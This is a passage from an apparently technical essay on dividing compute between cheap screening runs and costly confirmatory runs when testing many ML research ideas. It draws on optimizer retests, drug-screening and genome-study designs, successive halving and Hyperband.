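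The small run's settings also matter. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 data recipes on a 125-million-parameter model and on a 1-billion-parameter model whose settings they tuned separately for each recipe. At a usual learning rate (the size of each training step), the small model ranked many recipes in the wrong order. In one comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which of two recipes performed better. With a learning rate 30 times lower than usual, the rank correlation between the small and large models rose above 0.95. If the two models' scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, that means they rank about 90% of recipe pairs in the same order.

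The paper's explanation starts from a single training step. With learning rate η, the change in test loss is approximately −η times the match between the training and test gradients, plus η² times a term that depends on how curved the loss is. At a tiny η, only the match matters, and it reflects how useful the data is. At an ordinary η, the curvature term can reverse the ranking of datasets. Using a tiny η is a clever way to compare data, but it would make little sense for testing an idea that works by allowing larger steps.

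### An easier metric

Small models often can't solve a benchmark, so their scores reflect only luck. The operator can measure how much probability a model gives to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. This probability changes even when the model gets the question wrong.

Heineman and colleagues used Magnusson and colleagues' models to test whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts its decision accuracy. The ratio is the spread of scores across models divided by the noise in each score, and its correlation with decision accuracy across benchmarks was 0.79. Switching from each benchmark's usual score to bits per byte on the correct answers raised both the ratio and decision accuracy. The table shows decision accuracy when runs with 150 million parameters are used to predict results at 1 billion.

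| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 74% | 95% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55% | 80% |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 73% | 73% |
| HumanEval (code) | 74% | 96% |
| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| Average score over 30 benchmarks | 77% | 84% |

These decision accuracies use the same metric at both model sizes, so the right-hand column shows how well bits per byte at 150 million parameters predicts bits per byte at 1 billion. An operator who wants more problems solved needs to know whether it also predicts how many problems the larger model solves. When Magnusson and colleagues used answer probabilities for the small models and kept accuracy as the full-scale target, decision accuracy rose from near chance to 80% on code but stayed near chance on mathematics. On mathematics, it passed 80% only when they also changed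 the full-scale target to answer probabilities.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports a similar limit for loss on generic text, which correlates poorly with later benchmark scores when the candidates are different text collections. Loss works much better when every candidate trains on the same data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models trained on the same data to equal loss have about equal abilities, even if their sizes or architectures differ. Loss is therefore a reasonable screening metric for a new optimizer or architecture but a risky one for new data.

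### Optimizers and architectures

An optimizer is the rule that turns each batch of training examples into changes to the model. AdamW is the usual choice for language models, and many papers claim that a replacement trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, retested eleven optimizers on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer carefully. They measured speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the new optimizer used.

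Much of the claimed advantage came from poorly tuned baselines. Changing only the learning rate in one popular AdamW recipe made it about twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best speedup fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, where it no longer improved benchmark scores. Muon was the best optimizer in many of the smaller tests, but a curve fitted to the runs predicts that it would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This prediction is an extrapolation, since no model of that size was trained.

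These results show that correlation doesn't measure how much gains shrink at larger scale. If every gain shrank by the same proportion between the small run and the large one, the correlation would still be perfect, but the best-ranked changes might no longer be worth adopting. An operator needs to know how much of a small-scale gain remains in the large run, as well as whether the ranking stays the same.

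Shorter training changed how the optimizers ranked too. Muon led when models trained on 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at 160 or more. Loss curves also crossed near the end of training, when the learning rate falls toward zero, so the optimizer leading partway through often didn't finish first. Magnusson and colleagues found that when comparing data, an unfinished run of a larger model was as good a guide as a finished run that used the same compute. Stopping early is therefore a sensible way to save compute when comparing data, but not when comparing optimizers. A short run that compares optimizers should at least complete its own schedule, with the learning rate falling to its final value.

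Lourie and colleagues argue that small models have a worse reputation than they deserve because researchers tune them too little. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted a scaling law, and tested its predictions on models of up to 268 million. They found no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per size, but one became visible with 64 combinations and was accurate with 256. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

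Given those shares, four random settings have a 28% chance of including a near-best one at 4 million parameters and a 73% chance at 134 million. Reaching 73% at the smaller size takes sixteen settings. If data grows in proportion to model size, those sixteen runs together still use less than 2% of the compute of one run at 134 million. The baseline needs the same number of tries, or the new idea could look better just because it had more chances at a good result.

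Lourie and colleagues tested small experiments on a question that took the field years to settle: where to place normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. The experiments gave the accepted answer, that placing them before the main operations works better as models grow. This is encouraging, but they knew the answer in advance. They also found that small errors compound when they extrapolate the loss itself, so they trust small runs more for the direction of a trend than for exact predictions.

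### What each shortcut saves

| Shortcut | Saving | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a run early | Proportional to the steps skipped | It favours ideas that learn quickly at first, and optimizer rankings can reverse late in training |
| Training on less data | Proportional to the tokens removed | The best optimizer can depend on the number of tokens per parameter |
| Using a smaller model | Proportional to the parameters removed, or to the square of the reduction if data shrinks too | Gains can fade with size, and poor tuning distorts results more |
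| Using an easier metric | Little by itself, but it makes smaller models informative | It may predict itself better than the outcome that matters |

A fixed time limit, such as the five minutes in *autoresearch*, rewards changes that make each step faster, which is useful if they stay faster at full scale. But it also penalizes any idea whose benefits appear only in a long run.

### Auditing the screen with a random sample

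Published figures can suggest a reasonable screening run, but they can't show how well it will predict larger-run results for a particular programme's ideas. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes the general point that researchers have to train larger models to establish whether results from small runs carry over.

The usual check is to scale up only the winners, as Karpathy did when he moved his agent's changes from a smaller model to a larger one. This shows whether those changes work at the larger scale, but it gives a poor estimate of how well the screen predicts results there. The winners all have high screening scores, and this narrow range lowers the correlation between those scores and the larger-scale results. If the true correlation is 0.5 and the operator checks only ideas that scored more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the expected correlation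 among them is about 0.22. Scaling up only the winners also can't show how many good ideas the screen rejected.

For a better audit, the operator picks ideas at random from everything the programme has screened, including those it rejected, and trains each one at full scale with the tuning it would get in real use. The operator then calculates the correlation between the original screening scores and the full-scale gains. The slope of a line fitted to the same points shows how much of a small-scale gain remains at full scale, on average.

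The estimated correlation between screening and full-scale results will be rough. If the measured correlation is 0.5, a sample of 30 gives a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.73, and a sample of 100 narrows it to 0.34 to 0.63. Noise in the full-scale runs also lowers the measured correlation. If seed noise accounts for a quarter of the variance in full-scale results, dividing by √0.75 corrects for this and turns a measured 0.43 into 0.50. Noise in the screening run needs no such correction, because it will be just as large in the next screen.

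Random sampling is inefficient when successes are rare. With a 5% base rate, 30 random ideas contain one or two real improvements on average and have a 21% chance of containing none. The operator can instead sample high scorers more heavily and correct for it afterwards. In the running example, auditing one in 40 of the 789 apparent wins and one in 900 of the other ideas also takes about 30 runs, but these would include about four real improvements. Each audited win counts 40 times in the correlation and each of the other audited ideas counts 900 times, so the weighted sample represents the whole pool. Because of that 900-fold weight, a surprising result from just one of the other ideas can change the correlation a lot.

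The audit takes a substantial share of the budget. If a full-scale run uses as much compute as 44 screening runs, as in the step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, 30 full-scale runs use about 13% of a budget of 10,000 screening runs. But the operator can reuse the results to evaluate a different screening run, by trying it on the same 30 ideas and comparing the scores with the full-scale gains already on file. Scannell and Bosley similarly recommend a standard collection of known drugs on which companies could calibrate their tests. Once the operator knows how much compute each candidate screen uses and has estimated its correlation ρ, they can compare the screens by ρ·m_N, where N is the number of ideas the budget would cover. Comparing many screens on only 30 ideas brings back the winner's curse, so it's wise to check the chosen one on a few fresh ideas.

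The result applies only to the kinds of ideas in the sample. A screen that ranks datasets well may rank optimizers badly, so a programme that tests both should estimate the screen's predictive validity separately for each. Predictive validity may also decline during the programme. Once the researchers have adopted the ideas that help at both scales, more of the remaining high-scoring ideas may help only in the small run. Similarly, the best drug tests became less useful once they had led to treatments for the diseases they suited. Auditing a few random ideas at a time throughout the programme would give the operator a chance to notice a decline.

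## Setting the threshold and splitting the budget

After choosing a screening run, the operator has to decide how high an idea must score to move on to confirmation and how much of the budget to reserve for confirmation. These are a single decision, because the threshold determines how many ideas pass, and that number determines how much compute confirming them takes.

### The cost of an idea

Every idea uses one screen, but only an idea that passes also uses a confirmation. If screening costs c, confirming costs C and a share q of ideas pass, then

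average cost per idea = c + qC.

The ideas that pass are a mixture of useless and real ones. With base rate b, and with the screen's false positive rate α₁ and power p₁,

q = (1 − b)α₁ + bp₁.

A real improvement has to pass both tests before the operator accepts it. If the confirmatory test has power p₂, a share b·p₁·p₂ of all ideas end up as accepted real improvements, so

real improvements per unit of compute = b·p₁·p₂ / (c + qC).

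The *verification share* is the fraction of total compute that goes to confirmatory runs, which is qC/(c + qC).

In the running example, c is 1 run and C is 10. At a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations, 789 of 10,000 ideas passed the screen, so q is 7.9%. Confirmation therefore adds an average of 0.79 runs per idea, for a total of 1.79. The budget of 10,000 runs covers about 5,590 ideas, of which 280 are real. About 31% of the real ideas, or 86, pass the screen, and 80% of those, or 69, pass confirmation.

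The same calculation at other thresholds gives this table.

| Screening threshold | Ideas that pass | Ideas the budget covers | Verification share | Real improvements accepted | Useless ideas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 2,338 | 77% | 65 | 7 |
| 1 | 18% | 3,627 | 64% | 72 | 5 |
| 1.15 | 14% | 4,152 | 58% | 73 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 8% | 5,590 | 44% | 69 | 4 |
| 2 | 3% | 7,719 | 23% | 49 | 2 |
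| 2.33 | 1.4% | 8,763 | 12% | 32 | 1 |

The best threshold is about 1.15, where the operator accepts 73 real improvements and 5 useless ideas, a false discovery rate of 6%. The strict single-stage designs described earlier accepted at most 46 real improvements and had higher false discovery rates. The best single-stage design that matches the 6% rate tests about 900 ideas with eleven runs each and finds only about 31 real improvements.

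### Why the best threshold is lenient

At a threshold of 1.15, one useless idea in eight passes the screen, and more than half the compute goes to checking apparent wins, most of which are false. Even so, the alternative uses of the compute are worse.

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold very slightly. A few more ideas go to confirmation, all with scores almost exactly at the threshold t. Each one uses C units of compute and yields a real improvement with probability P(real | t) × p₂. If the operator instead spent that compute on the programme as a whole, by screening new ideas and confirming the winners, it would yield C × R, where R is the number of real improvements per unit of compute. Lowering the threshold helps as long as the first quantity is larger. At the best threshold the two are equal, so

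P(real | t) = C·R / p₂.

Setting the derivative of the yield formula to zero gives the same condition. In the running example, R is 73/10,000, so the right-hand side is 10 × 0.0073/0.80, or about 9%. The operator should confirm any idea with at least a 9% chance of being real. A score of 1.15 raises an idea's chance of being real from the 5% base rate to 9%.

An idea with only a 9% chance of being real is still worth ten more runs, because ten runs spent any other way would produce only 0.073 real improvements on average. At a threshold of 2, the operator drops every idea with a 9% to 19% chance of being real, even though confirming any of them would be a better use of ten runs than the programme's average.

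### Why the exact split matters little

As the threshold rises from 0.75 to 1.5, the verification share falls from 71% to 44%, but the yield stays within 6% of its maximum because two effects nearly cancel. For example, lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1 cuts the number of ideas the budget covers by 35%, but it also raises the screen's power from 31% to 50%, so the screen rejects a smaller share of the good ideas.

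Changing the number of confirmatory runs makes just as little difference. If the operator keeps the 1% false positive rate and adjusts the screening threshold accordingly, confirming with seven runs instead of ten gives 70 real improvements, and confirming with twelve gives 72.

Large errors in the threshold do matter, and setting it too high loses more real improvements than setting it too low. A threshold of 2, which is 0.85 too high, loses a third of them, while a threshold of 0.3, which is 0.85 too low, loses about a sixth. An operator who is unsure should therefore err on the lenient side, provided the confirmatory test is strict enough to catch the false positives that pass screening.

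The condition for the best threshold also provides a check during the programme. Ideas that only just passed screening should survive confirmation about as often as the compute used to confirm one idea would produce an accepted idea elsewhere in the programme. In the running example, that is about 8% of the time, counting false acceptances. If borderline ideas survive much more often, the threshold is too high. The check is imprecise, since 7 successes in 100 borderline ideas are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 14%, but a rough estimate is enough because small errors in the threshold make little difference near the optimum.

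### What moves the optimum

The next table shows the best threshold after each change to a single assumption. Thresholds are still in standard deviations of single-run noise, and each idea still gets one screening run. When the gain changes, the number of confirmatory runs also changes to keep the power at 80% or slightly above.

| Change to the running example | Best threshold | Verification share | Real improvements accepted | False discovery rate |
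|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 58% | 73 | 6% |
| Base rate of 1% | 1.17 | 55% | 15 | 26% |
| Base rate of 20% | 1.06 | 68% | 245 | 2% |
| Gains twice as large, 3 confirmatory runs | 1.27 | 29% | 238 | 3% |
| Gains half as large, 40 confirmatory runs | 1.34 | 79% | 17 | 10% |
| Each confirmatory run costs ten times as much | 2.06 | 72% | 16 | 3% |

The base rate b hardly affects the best threshold when real ideas are rare. Almost all the apparent wins are then useless, so the average compute used per idea depends very little on b. The yield is therefore roughly proportional to b at every threshold, and about the same threshold is best for any small base rate. This helps because an operator rarely knows the base rate at the start.

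The base rate has a large effect on how far the operator can trust the accepted ideas. When only 1% of the ideas tested are real improvements, about a quarter of the accepted ones are false. Tightening the confirmatory test solves this more efficiently than a stricter screen, which would throw away real improvements. If the operator lowers the final false positive rate from 1% to 0.2%, confirmation takes 14 runs instead of 10, and the programme accepts 13 real improvements instead of 15, but the false discovery rate drops from 26% to 6%.

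Effect size matters more than anything else in the table. Halving the gain quadruples the number of confirmatory runs and cuts the yield from 73 to 17. The operator can raise the yield to 18 by screening each idea four times instead of once. Every idea then gets four times as many runs as in the running example, making the design a copy of the original at a quarter of the size.

The threshold rises when confirmatory runs need more compute. If each run needs ten times as much, as it might on a larger model, far fewer ideas pass the stricter threshold, so verification's share of the budget rises only from 58% to 72%.

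The best threshold doesn't depend on the total budget. Doubling the budget doubles both the number of ideas tested and the number of real improvements found. This holds only if the automated researchers can always supply another idea. When the list of candidates is fixed, the best design can be quite different, as it is in drug screening.

### A fixed library of compounds

In *Optimal design for high-throughput screening via false discovery rate control*, Feng, Basu and colleagues (2017) worked out how to divide a drug-screening budget between the first test of every compound and the more accurate, more expensive test of the promising ones, called hits. They observe that most laboratories measure each compound only once in the first stage, and that no one plans the split between stages to get the most discoveries for the money.

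They start with a *mixture model*, which treats the library as two populations mixed together. A share p of the compounds are useful and the rest do nothing. Each measurement is the compound's true effect plus noise with variance σ₀². Useless compounds have no effect, while the effects of useful ones follow a bell curve centred on zero with variance σ_μ². Both kinds therefore average zero, and useful compounds stand out only because their results spread more widely. After r repeats, the averaged measurements have variance

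σ₀²/r for useless compounds, and σ_μ² + σ₀²/r for useful ones.

More repeats narrow the first curve toward zero but leave most of the second curve's spread, so the two become easier to tell apart.

The budget links the two stages. If m compounds get r₁ first-stage repeats at a price of c₁ each, and h of them go on to r₂ second-stage repeats at a price of c₂ each, then

B = c₁·r₁·m + c₂·r₂·h.

Once the laboratory has chosen r₁ and h, the money that remains determines r₂.

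Feng and colleagues put the limit on false discoveries entirely in the second stage, since in their view the first stage exists only to save money. For each compound they calculate the *local false discovery rate*, the probability that it is useless given its measurement x:

(1 − p)f₀(x) / [(1 − p)f₀(x) + p·f₁(x)],

where f₀ and f₁ are the heights of the two bell curves at x. They rank the compounds from the lowest probability to the highest and accept as many as they can while the average probability among those accepted stays at or below the limit. That average is the expected share of false hits. Suppose the four best compounds have probabilities of 1%, 2%, 4% and 12% of being useless. Their average is 4.75%, so a 5% limit allows all four, even though the last one alone would exceed it.

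The last step is to search every combination of r₁ and h. For each one, a computer simulates both stages 100 times with the estimated noise and effects, applies the limit, and counts the confirmed hits. The laboratory uses the combination with the highest average count. In simulations with 500 compounds and a budget of $250,000, the design chosen this way found more true hits than a two-stage design with the first stage fixed at ten repeats, and both kept the false discovery rate near 5%.

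Feng and colleagues then applied the method to a real library of 51,840 compounds, which an earlier team had tested for activity against a protein fragment linked to Alzheimer's disease. They didn't know what the tests had cost, so they assumed a budget of $500,000, a price of $1 for a first-stage test, and several prices for a second-stage test three times as precise. The table gives the best design at each price, with shares calculated from their figures.

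| Price of a second-stage test | First-stage repeats | Compounds carried forward | Second-stage repeats | Expected true hits | Share of spending on confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 7 | 4,936 (9.5%) | 13 | 524 | 26% |
| $5 | 7 | 3,036 (5.9%) | 10 | 505 | 29% |
| $10 | 7 | 1,836 (3.5%) | 7 | 486 | 26% |
| $50 | 6 | 1,136 (2.2%) | 3 | 444 | 35% |

The $5 design as published would exceed the budget by about 3%, but it would fit with nine second-stage repeats. Here too, the number of true hits changes little near the optimum. A 25-fold rise in the price of the second test reduces the true hits found by only 15%, because the optimal design then carries fewer compounds forward and repeats them less often.

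These designs test every compound six or seven times before dropping any, whereas one screening run is best in the running example. Most of the difference comes from the fixed library. Testing each compound once uses only $51,840, about a tenth of the budget, and the rest can only be spent on repeats because the laboratory has no new compounds to test. An operator with an unlimited supply of ideas can always screen a new one instead.

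The best design for the running example changes in the same way when ideas are scarce. If the automated researchers could supply only 1,000 ideas for the 10,000 runs, the best design would screen each idea five or six times, spend 40 to 50% of the budget on confirmation, and find about 46 of the 50 real improvements. Screening each idea once would find about 42. An operator should therefore compare the budget with the number of worthwhile ideas before choosing single-run screening.

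The drug example also favors repeats because its effects vary in size. In the running example every real idea has the same gain, but under the estimates that Feng and colleagues used, about a third of the useful compounds have an effect smaller than the noise in one measurement, so a single test would miss most of them.

The estimates are shaky. The estimated share of useful compounds in the library was 8.0% from one set of measurements, 1.3% from another and 1.7% from the third. Feng and colleagues used the 1.3% set, which implies about 680 useful compounds, so the designs in the table would find roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of them. With the 8.0% estimate, the expected number of hits would be very different. The prices are also assumptions, so the table is better evidence of how the best design responds to price than of what any laboratory should have spent.

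### Two-stage genome studies

Geneticists faced a similar problem in the early 2000s. A *genome-wide association study* compares people who have a disease (cases) with people who don't (controls) at hundreds of thousands of places in their DNA, called *markers*, to find variants that are more common in the cases. Almost all markers have nothing to do with the disease. In a two-stage study, researchers test every marker on some of the people, then test only the most promising markers on the rest. A marker corresponds to an idea, and each person tested corresponds to a run.

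Satagopan, Verbel and colleagues (2002), in *Two-stage designs for gene-disease association studies*, looked for the design with the most power when the total number of marker tests is fixed. In their simulations, spending 75% of the tests on screening every marker and the other 25% on retesting the top 10% gave close to the best power over a broad range of conditions, as long as the markers were at most weakly correlated. Under this split, each promising marker gets about three times as many tests in the second stage as in the first.

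The best split changes when the number of people is limited rather than the number of tests. For that case, Satagopan, Venkatraman and Begg (2004), in *Two-stage designs for gene-disease association studies with sample size constraints*, recommend testing all the markers on half of the people and the top 10% of markers on the other half. This uses 50% + 10% × 50% = 55% of the tests that a one-stage study would need, and in their simulations it lost minimal power.

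Other designs minimize the cost of reaching a chosen power. Satagopan and Elston (2003), in *Optimal two-stage genotyping in population-based association studies*, found that using two stages typically halves the cost of a study with nearly the same power. They also found that with many markers, the number truly associated with the disease has little influence on the best design, which agrees with the small effect of the base rate in the running example.

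Their best design doesn't depend on the strength of the markers' signal either, which seems to conflict with the large changes in verification share that came with larger or smaller gains. The likely reason is that they describe the design relative to a one-stage study that already has the desired power. A weaker signal requires more people in both stages, but the proportions can stay the same. The same is true of the running example if the operator quadruples both the screening and the confirmatory runs to look for a gain half as large. A later review, *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010), likewise concludes that the best design depends mainly on the number of markers, the relative price of a test in each stage and the number of people available, and little on the genetic details.

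Stanhope and Skol (2012), in *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs*, report larger savings. Their cheapest two-stage designs with 78% power cost up to 80% less than a one-stage study with 80% power. In two cases they examined closely, the cheapest designs carried forward 8.5% and 0.7% of the markers to the second stage. Earlier methods put the same proportion of cases and controls in each stage. Letting the proportions differ accounted for part of the saving, and it cut costs by up to 40% compared with those methods when controls outnumbered cases.

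They also calculated how to redesign a study that loses funding after researchers have planned it. With half the money, the best redesigned study still had 68% power with eight controls for every case, but only 44% with equal numbers of cases and controls. The redesigned studies usually tested fewer people in the first stage, carried fewer markers forward and put more of their effort into the second stage. After a budget cut, an operator with an endless supply of ideas can simply test fewer of them with the same threshold.

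The best design in the running example carries forward 14% of ideas, close to the 10% in the genetic guidelines, but it spends much more on confirmation. Part of the reason is that the final test in Stanhope and Skol's designs pools the data from both stages of a genome study, so the second stage doesn't have to supply all the evidence. The guidelines also assume a fixed list of markers, as in the drug example.

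Selecting a fixed share of candidates, as the guidelines do, has a practical advantage over using a fixed score cutoff. A rule such as "confirm the top 14% of each batch" keeps the compute used for confirmation constant even if the operator underestimates the noise, because a wrong estimate doesn't change the order of the scores. The final test still needs an accurate noise estimate.

### When screening does not pay

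Screening uses runs that could have gone into the main test, so it has to improve that test enough to make up for them. In *Data-driven Design of Randomized Control Trials with Guaranteed Treatment Effects*, Cortes-Gomez, Raman and colleagues (2024) analyze this tradeoff for trials that compare several treatments. Their trial drops weak treatments after a first stage, then uses new participants to establish a level that one surviving treatment's effect very probably exceeds. The margin they subtract for uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of participants per treatment. Each treatment gets T/n participants if n treatments share T participants in a single stage, and s₂/k if k survivors share s₂ participants in a second stage. The two-stage trial therefore gives a more precise answer only if s₂/k is larger than T/n, and the extra precision is useful only if a good treatment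 is among the survivors.

The running example easily meets the condition on precision. Each apparent win gets ten confirmatory runs, while spreading the 10,000 runs evenly over the same 4,152 ideas would give each idea only 2.4. In the experiments by Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, using two stages instead of one helped most when the first stage was small, because that left more participants for the second. They also prove that if better treatments tend to give better results at every level, keeping the top scorers is at least as good as any other way of choosing the same number of treatments.

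Whether the survivors are better than the candidates the screen drops is a separate question that depends on how unevenly the gains are distributed. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studies this for a different kind of test, in which people say which of two AI models' answers they prefer. The difference between the models may be large on some types of prompt and small on others. Lee asks whether it helps to collect a few judgments on every type, then collect the rest only on the types with the largest apparent differences.

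Write δ for the preference margin on one type of prompt, the amount by which the probability of preferring one model differs from one half. Near zero, the information in a judgment is proportional to δ². If the judgments are spread across all types in proportion to how often each occurs, B judgments provide information proportional to B × (average δ² over all types). With m types and s screening judgments on each, the second stage has only B − ms judgments left, and they provide information proportional to

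(B − ms) × (average δ² over the types kept).

Screening therefore helps only if the average δ² among the types kept exceeds the overall average by enough to offset the judgments used for screening. When every type has about the same margin, which Lee calls a *diffuse* signal, the two averages are about equal and screening only wastes judgments. When a few types hold most of the difference, which is a *concentrated* signal, screening can help a lot. Lee suggests using two stages only if the top types hold at least 1.5 times their proportional share of the total δ². For example, if the test keeps the top 20% of types, they should hold at least 30% of the total.

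In simulations, as expected, two stages had more power than one at the same budget when the signal was concentrated and less when it was diffuse. Even when the signal was concentrated, the screen was poor at picking exactly the right types, but it helped because the types it kept held more than their share of the signal. Likewise, a noisy screen of ideas only has to raise the proportion of real improvements among the ideas it keeps.

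The evidence from real judgments is more limited, and comes from Lee's replay of two existing datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models on their own prompts, using two stages did not improve power on average and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions, using two stages raised the average probability of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1% across 15 pairs of models, with most of the gain in a few pairs. Both figures are barely above the 5% rate at which the test would report a difference between equally good models, so the replay shows at most a small benefit. Lee's screen chooses among prompt types within one comparison, not among competing ideas, but the argument about concentration applies to both.

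In the running example, 5% of the ideas hold all of the gain. Screening helps less as real improvements become more common. With everything else unchanged, two stages find more real improvements than ten runs on every idea until about 73% of ideas are real improvements. Above that level, it is better to skip the screen, because it removes few useless ideas and wrongly drops many good ones. The highest share that Hu and Tang measured after the first rewrite was 39%, so a research programme is unlikely to reach 73% unless its researchers already filter their ideas very well.

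Very small gains are a more likely problem. When gains are a tenth of the single-run noise, each confirmation takes the 1,000 runs calculated earlier, and a useful screen takes about 100. On a budget of 10,000 runs, the best two-stage design would find 0.7 real improvements on average, compared with 0.4 from testing every idea 1,000 times. No way of dividing the budget makes such a programme productive, so the operator has to find a less noisy measurement, get more compute or look for larger gains.

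## Adding stages between the first screen and the final test

When each confirmatory run needs ten times as much compute as a screening run, the two-stage design spends most of its budget on useless ideas. In the running example, one confirmation then takes ten runs of a larger model, or as much compute as 100 screening runs. The best threshold becomes 2.06, and the budget covers about 2,780 ideas. Of the 72 that pass the screen, 20 are real improvements and 52 are useless. Confirming all 72 uses 72% of the budget, and the operator ends up with about 16 real improvements.

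Screening every idea with five small runs instead of one helps a little, and the best two-stage design then finds about 23 real improvements. But most of the extra runs go to ideas that already looked poor after the first one. Repeating the small run only for ideas that did well the first time is better.

### A three-stage example

Suppose an idea passes the first stage if it scores at least 1 standard deviation on one small run. It then gets five fresh small runs and passes the middle stage if their average is at least 0.8. It gets the ten large runs only if it passes both stages.

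In the first stage, 15.9% of useless ideas and 50% of real ones pass, or 17.6% of all ideas. Averaging five runs cuts the noise to 1/√5 = 0.447. The middle threshold is therefore 0.8/0.447 = 1.79 standard deviations above a useless idea's average, and 3.7% of the remaining useless ideas pass. It is 0.2/0.447 = 0.45 standard deviations below a real idea's average, so 67% of the remaining real ones pass. That leaves 2.24% of all ideas for the large runs, and

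average cost per idea = 1 + 5 × 0.176 + 100 × 0.0224 = 4.12.

The budget of 10,000 covers about 2,430 ideas. The table follows them through the stages, with rounded figures.

| Stage | Real ideas entering | Useless ideas entering | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small run | 122 | 2,309 | 2,430 |
| Five fresh small runs | 61 | 366 | 2,135 |
| Ten large runs | 41 | 13 | 5,435 |
| Accepted | 33 | 0.1 | |

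Adding a middle stage lets the operator accept 33 real improvements instead of 16. The stage takes about a fifth of the budget and raises the share of real ideas among those that reach the large runs from 28% to 75%. Tuning the thresholds and the number of middle runs adds only about one more real improvement. Some strong research agents similarly increase the number of runs in stages, from one to three and then eight.

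The final test can also be lighter because so few useless ideas reach it. With five large runs and a 5% false positive rate, the operator accepts about 41 real improvements and one useless idea. The same test in a two-stage design would give a false discovery rate of about 18%.

The figures above assume that the gain and the noise are the same in small and large runs. If a gain halves at the larger scale while the noise stays the same, the final test's power falls from 80% to 23%, and the operator accepts 9 real improvements instead of 33. Wen and colleagues measured this kind of shrinkage in the speedups from new optimizers.

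Some ideas may help only in small runs, and repeating the small run can't reveal this. If another 5% of ideas were of this kind, they would take up over 40% of the places in the final test, and the yield with the middle stage would fall from 33 to 23. The yield without it would fall from 16 to 14, so the middle stage would still be worthwhile, but it would help less.

### Successive halving

An operator can add many stages without choosing a threshold for each. *Successive halving* needs only a list of n candidates and a total compute budget. It divides the budget equally among log₂ n rounds, rounded up. In each round, the remaining candidates share that round's budget equally, and the worse half is dropped. With 16 candidates and 256 units of compute, each of the four rounds has 64 units. All 16 candidates get 4 units each in the first round, then the best eight get 8 more each, the best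 four get 16 more each, and the last two get 32 more each.

The compute can go to longer training or to repeated runs. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the case where each candidate is a training run whose loss eventually settles at a final value. Rank the candidates by final loss, with the best first. Let Tᵢ be the training time after which every candidate's loss stays within half the gap between the best candidate and the i-th. From then on, the i-th candidate can't look better than the best one. Successive halving is guaranteed to return the best candidate if

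B > 2⌈log₂ n⌉ × the largest value of i(1 + Tᵢ), for i from 2 to n.

The factor i appears because a poor candidate only has to fall behind while many others remain and each has had little compute. Giving every candidate equal training requires n times the largest Tᵢ, because all of them must train until the closest rival can be told apart from the best. For example, suppose there are 1,024 candidates, and the closest rival takes 1,000 steps to tell apart from the best while all the others take 10. Equal training needs about 1,024,000 steps, while successive halving needs about 225,000.

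The operator can't check this condition in advance, because nobody knows how quickly the losses will settle. The guarantee also covers only the choice of the best candidate on the list, so successive halving returns a candidate even if all of them are useless.

### Hyperband

Successive halving does not specify how many candidates to start with. With a long list, each candidate gets little training before the first cut, while a short list may not include a good one. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) avoid the choice by running successive halving several times, each with a different number of candidates. They call each run a *bracket*. The operator sets the longest training allowed for one candidate and the share of candidates that survives each round.

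The table shows the paper's example, in which a candidate trains for at most 81 passes over the data. One third of the candidates survive each round, and each survivor's total training triples.

| Candidates at the start | Passes over the data before the first cut | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 5 |
| 27 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | 81 | 1 |

Hyperband's last bracket trains every configuration to the end, which protects the operator if early results are misleading. Running all the brackets takes up to five times as much compute as running one. In theory, Hyperband needs only logarithmically more compute than successive halving with a well-chosen starting point, even without information about how fast the losses settle.

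Li and colleagues tested Hyperband on hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. On three image datasets, it found good settings more than 20 times faster than fully training randomly chosen ones. Repeating only the most aggressive bracket did better still on two of the three, so a researcher who knows that early results are reliable can skip the cautious brackets.

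### Many workers at once

Both methods make every candidate in a round finish before any can advance, so one slow run can leave many machines idle. The textbook *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two workers. With hundreds of automated researchers, the waste could be large.

*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) removed the waiting with an asynchronous version called ASHA. A free worker checks the stages from the top down for a candidate that is in the top quarter of the results so far at its stage and hasn't yet advanced. If it finds one, it trains that candidate further. Otherwise it starts a new candidate at the bottom stage, so researchers can keep adding candidates for as long as they have ideas.

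Some candidates advance early and later fall outside the top quarter. Li and colleagues estimate that this happens to about √n of the first n candidates, which is about 100 of the 2,500 promotions when there are 10,000 ideas. Noise causes far more bad promotions. If each of the 10,000 ideas in the running example got one run, about 2,200 of the top 2,500 would be useless even if the operator waited for every result before promoting any.

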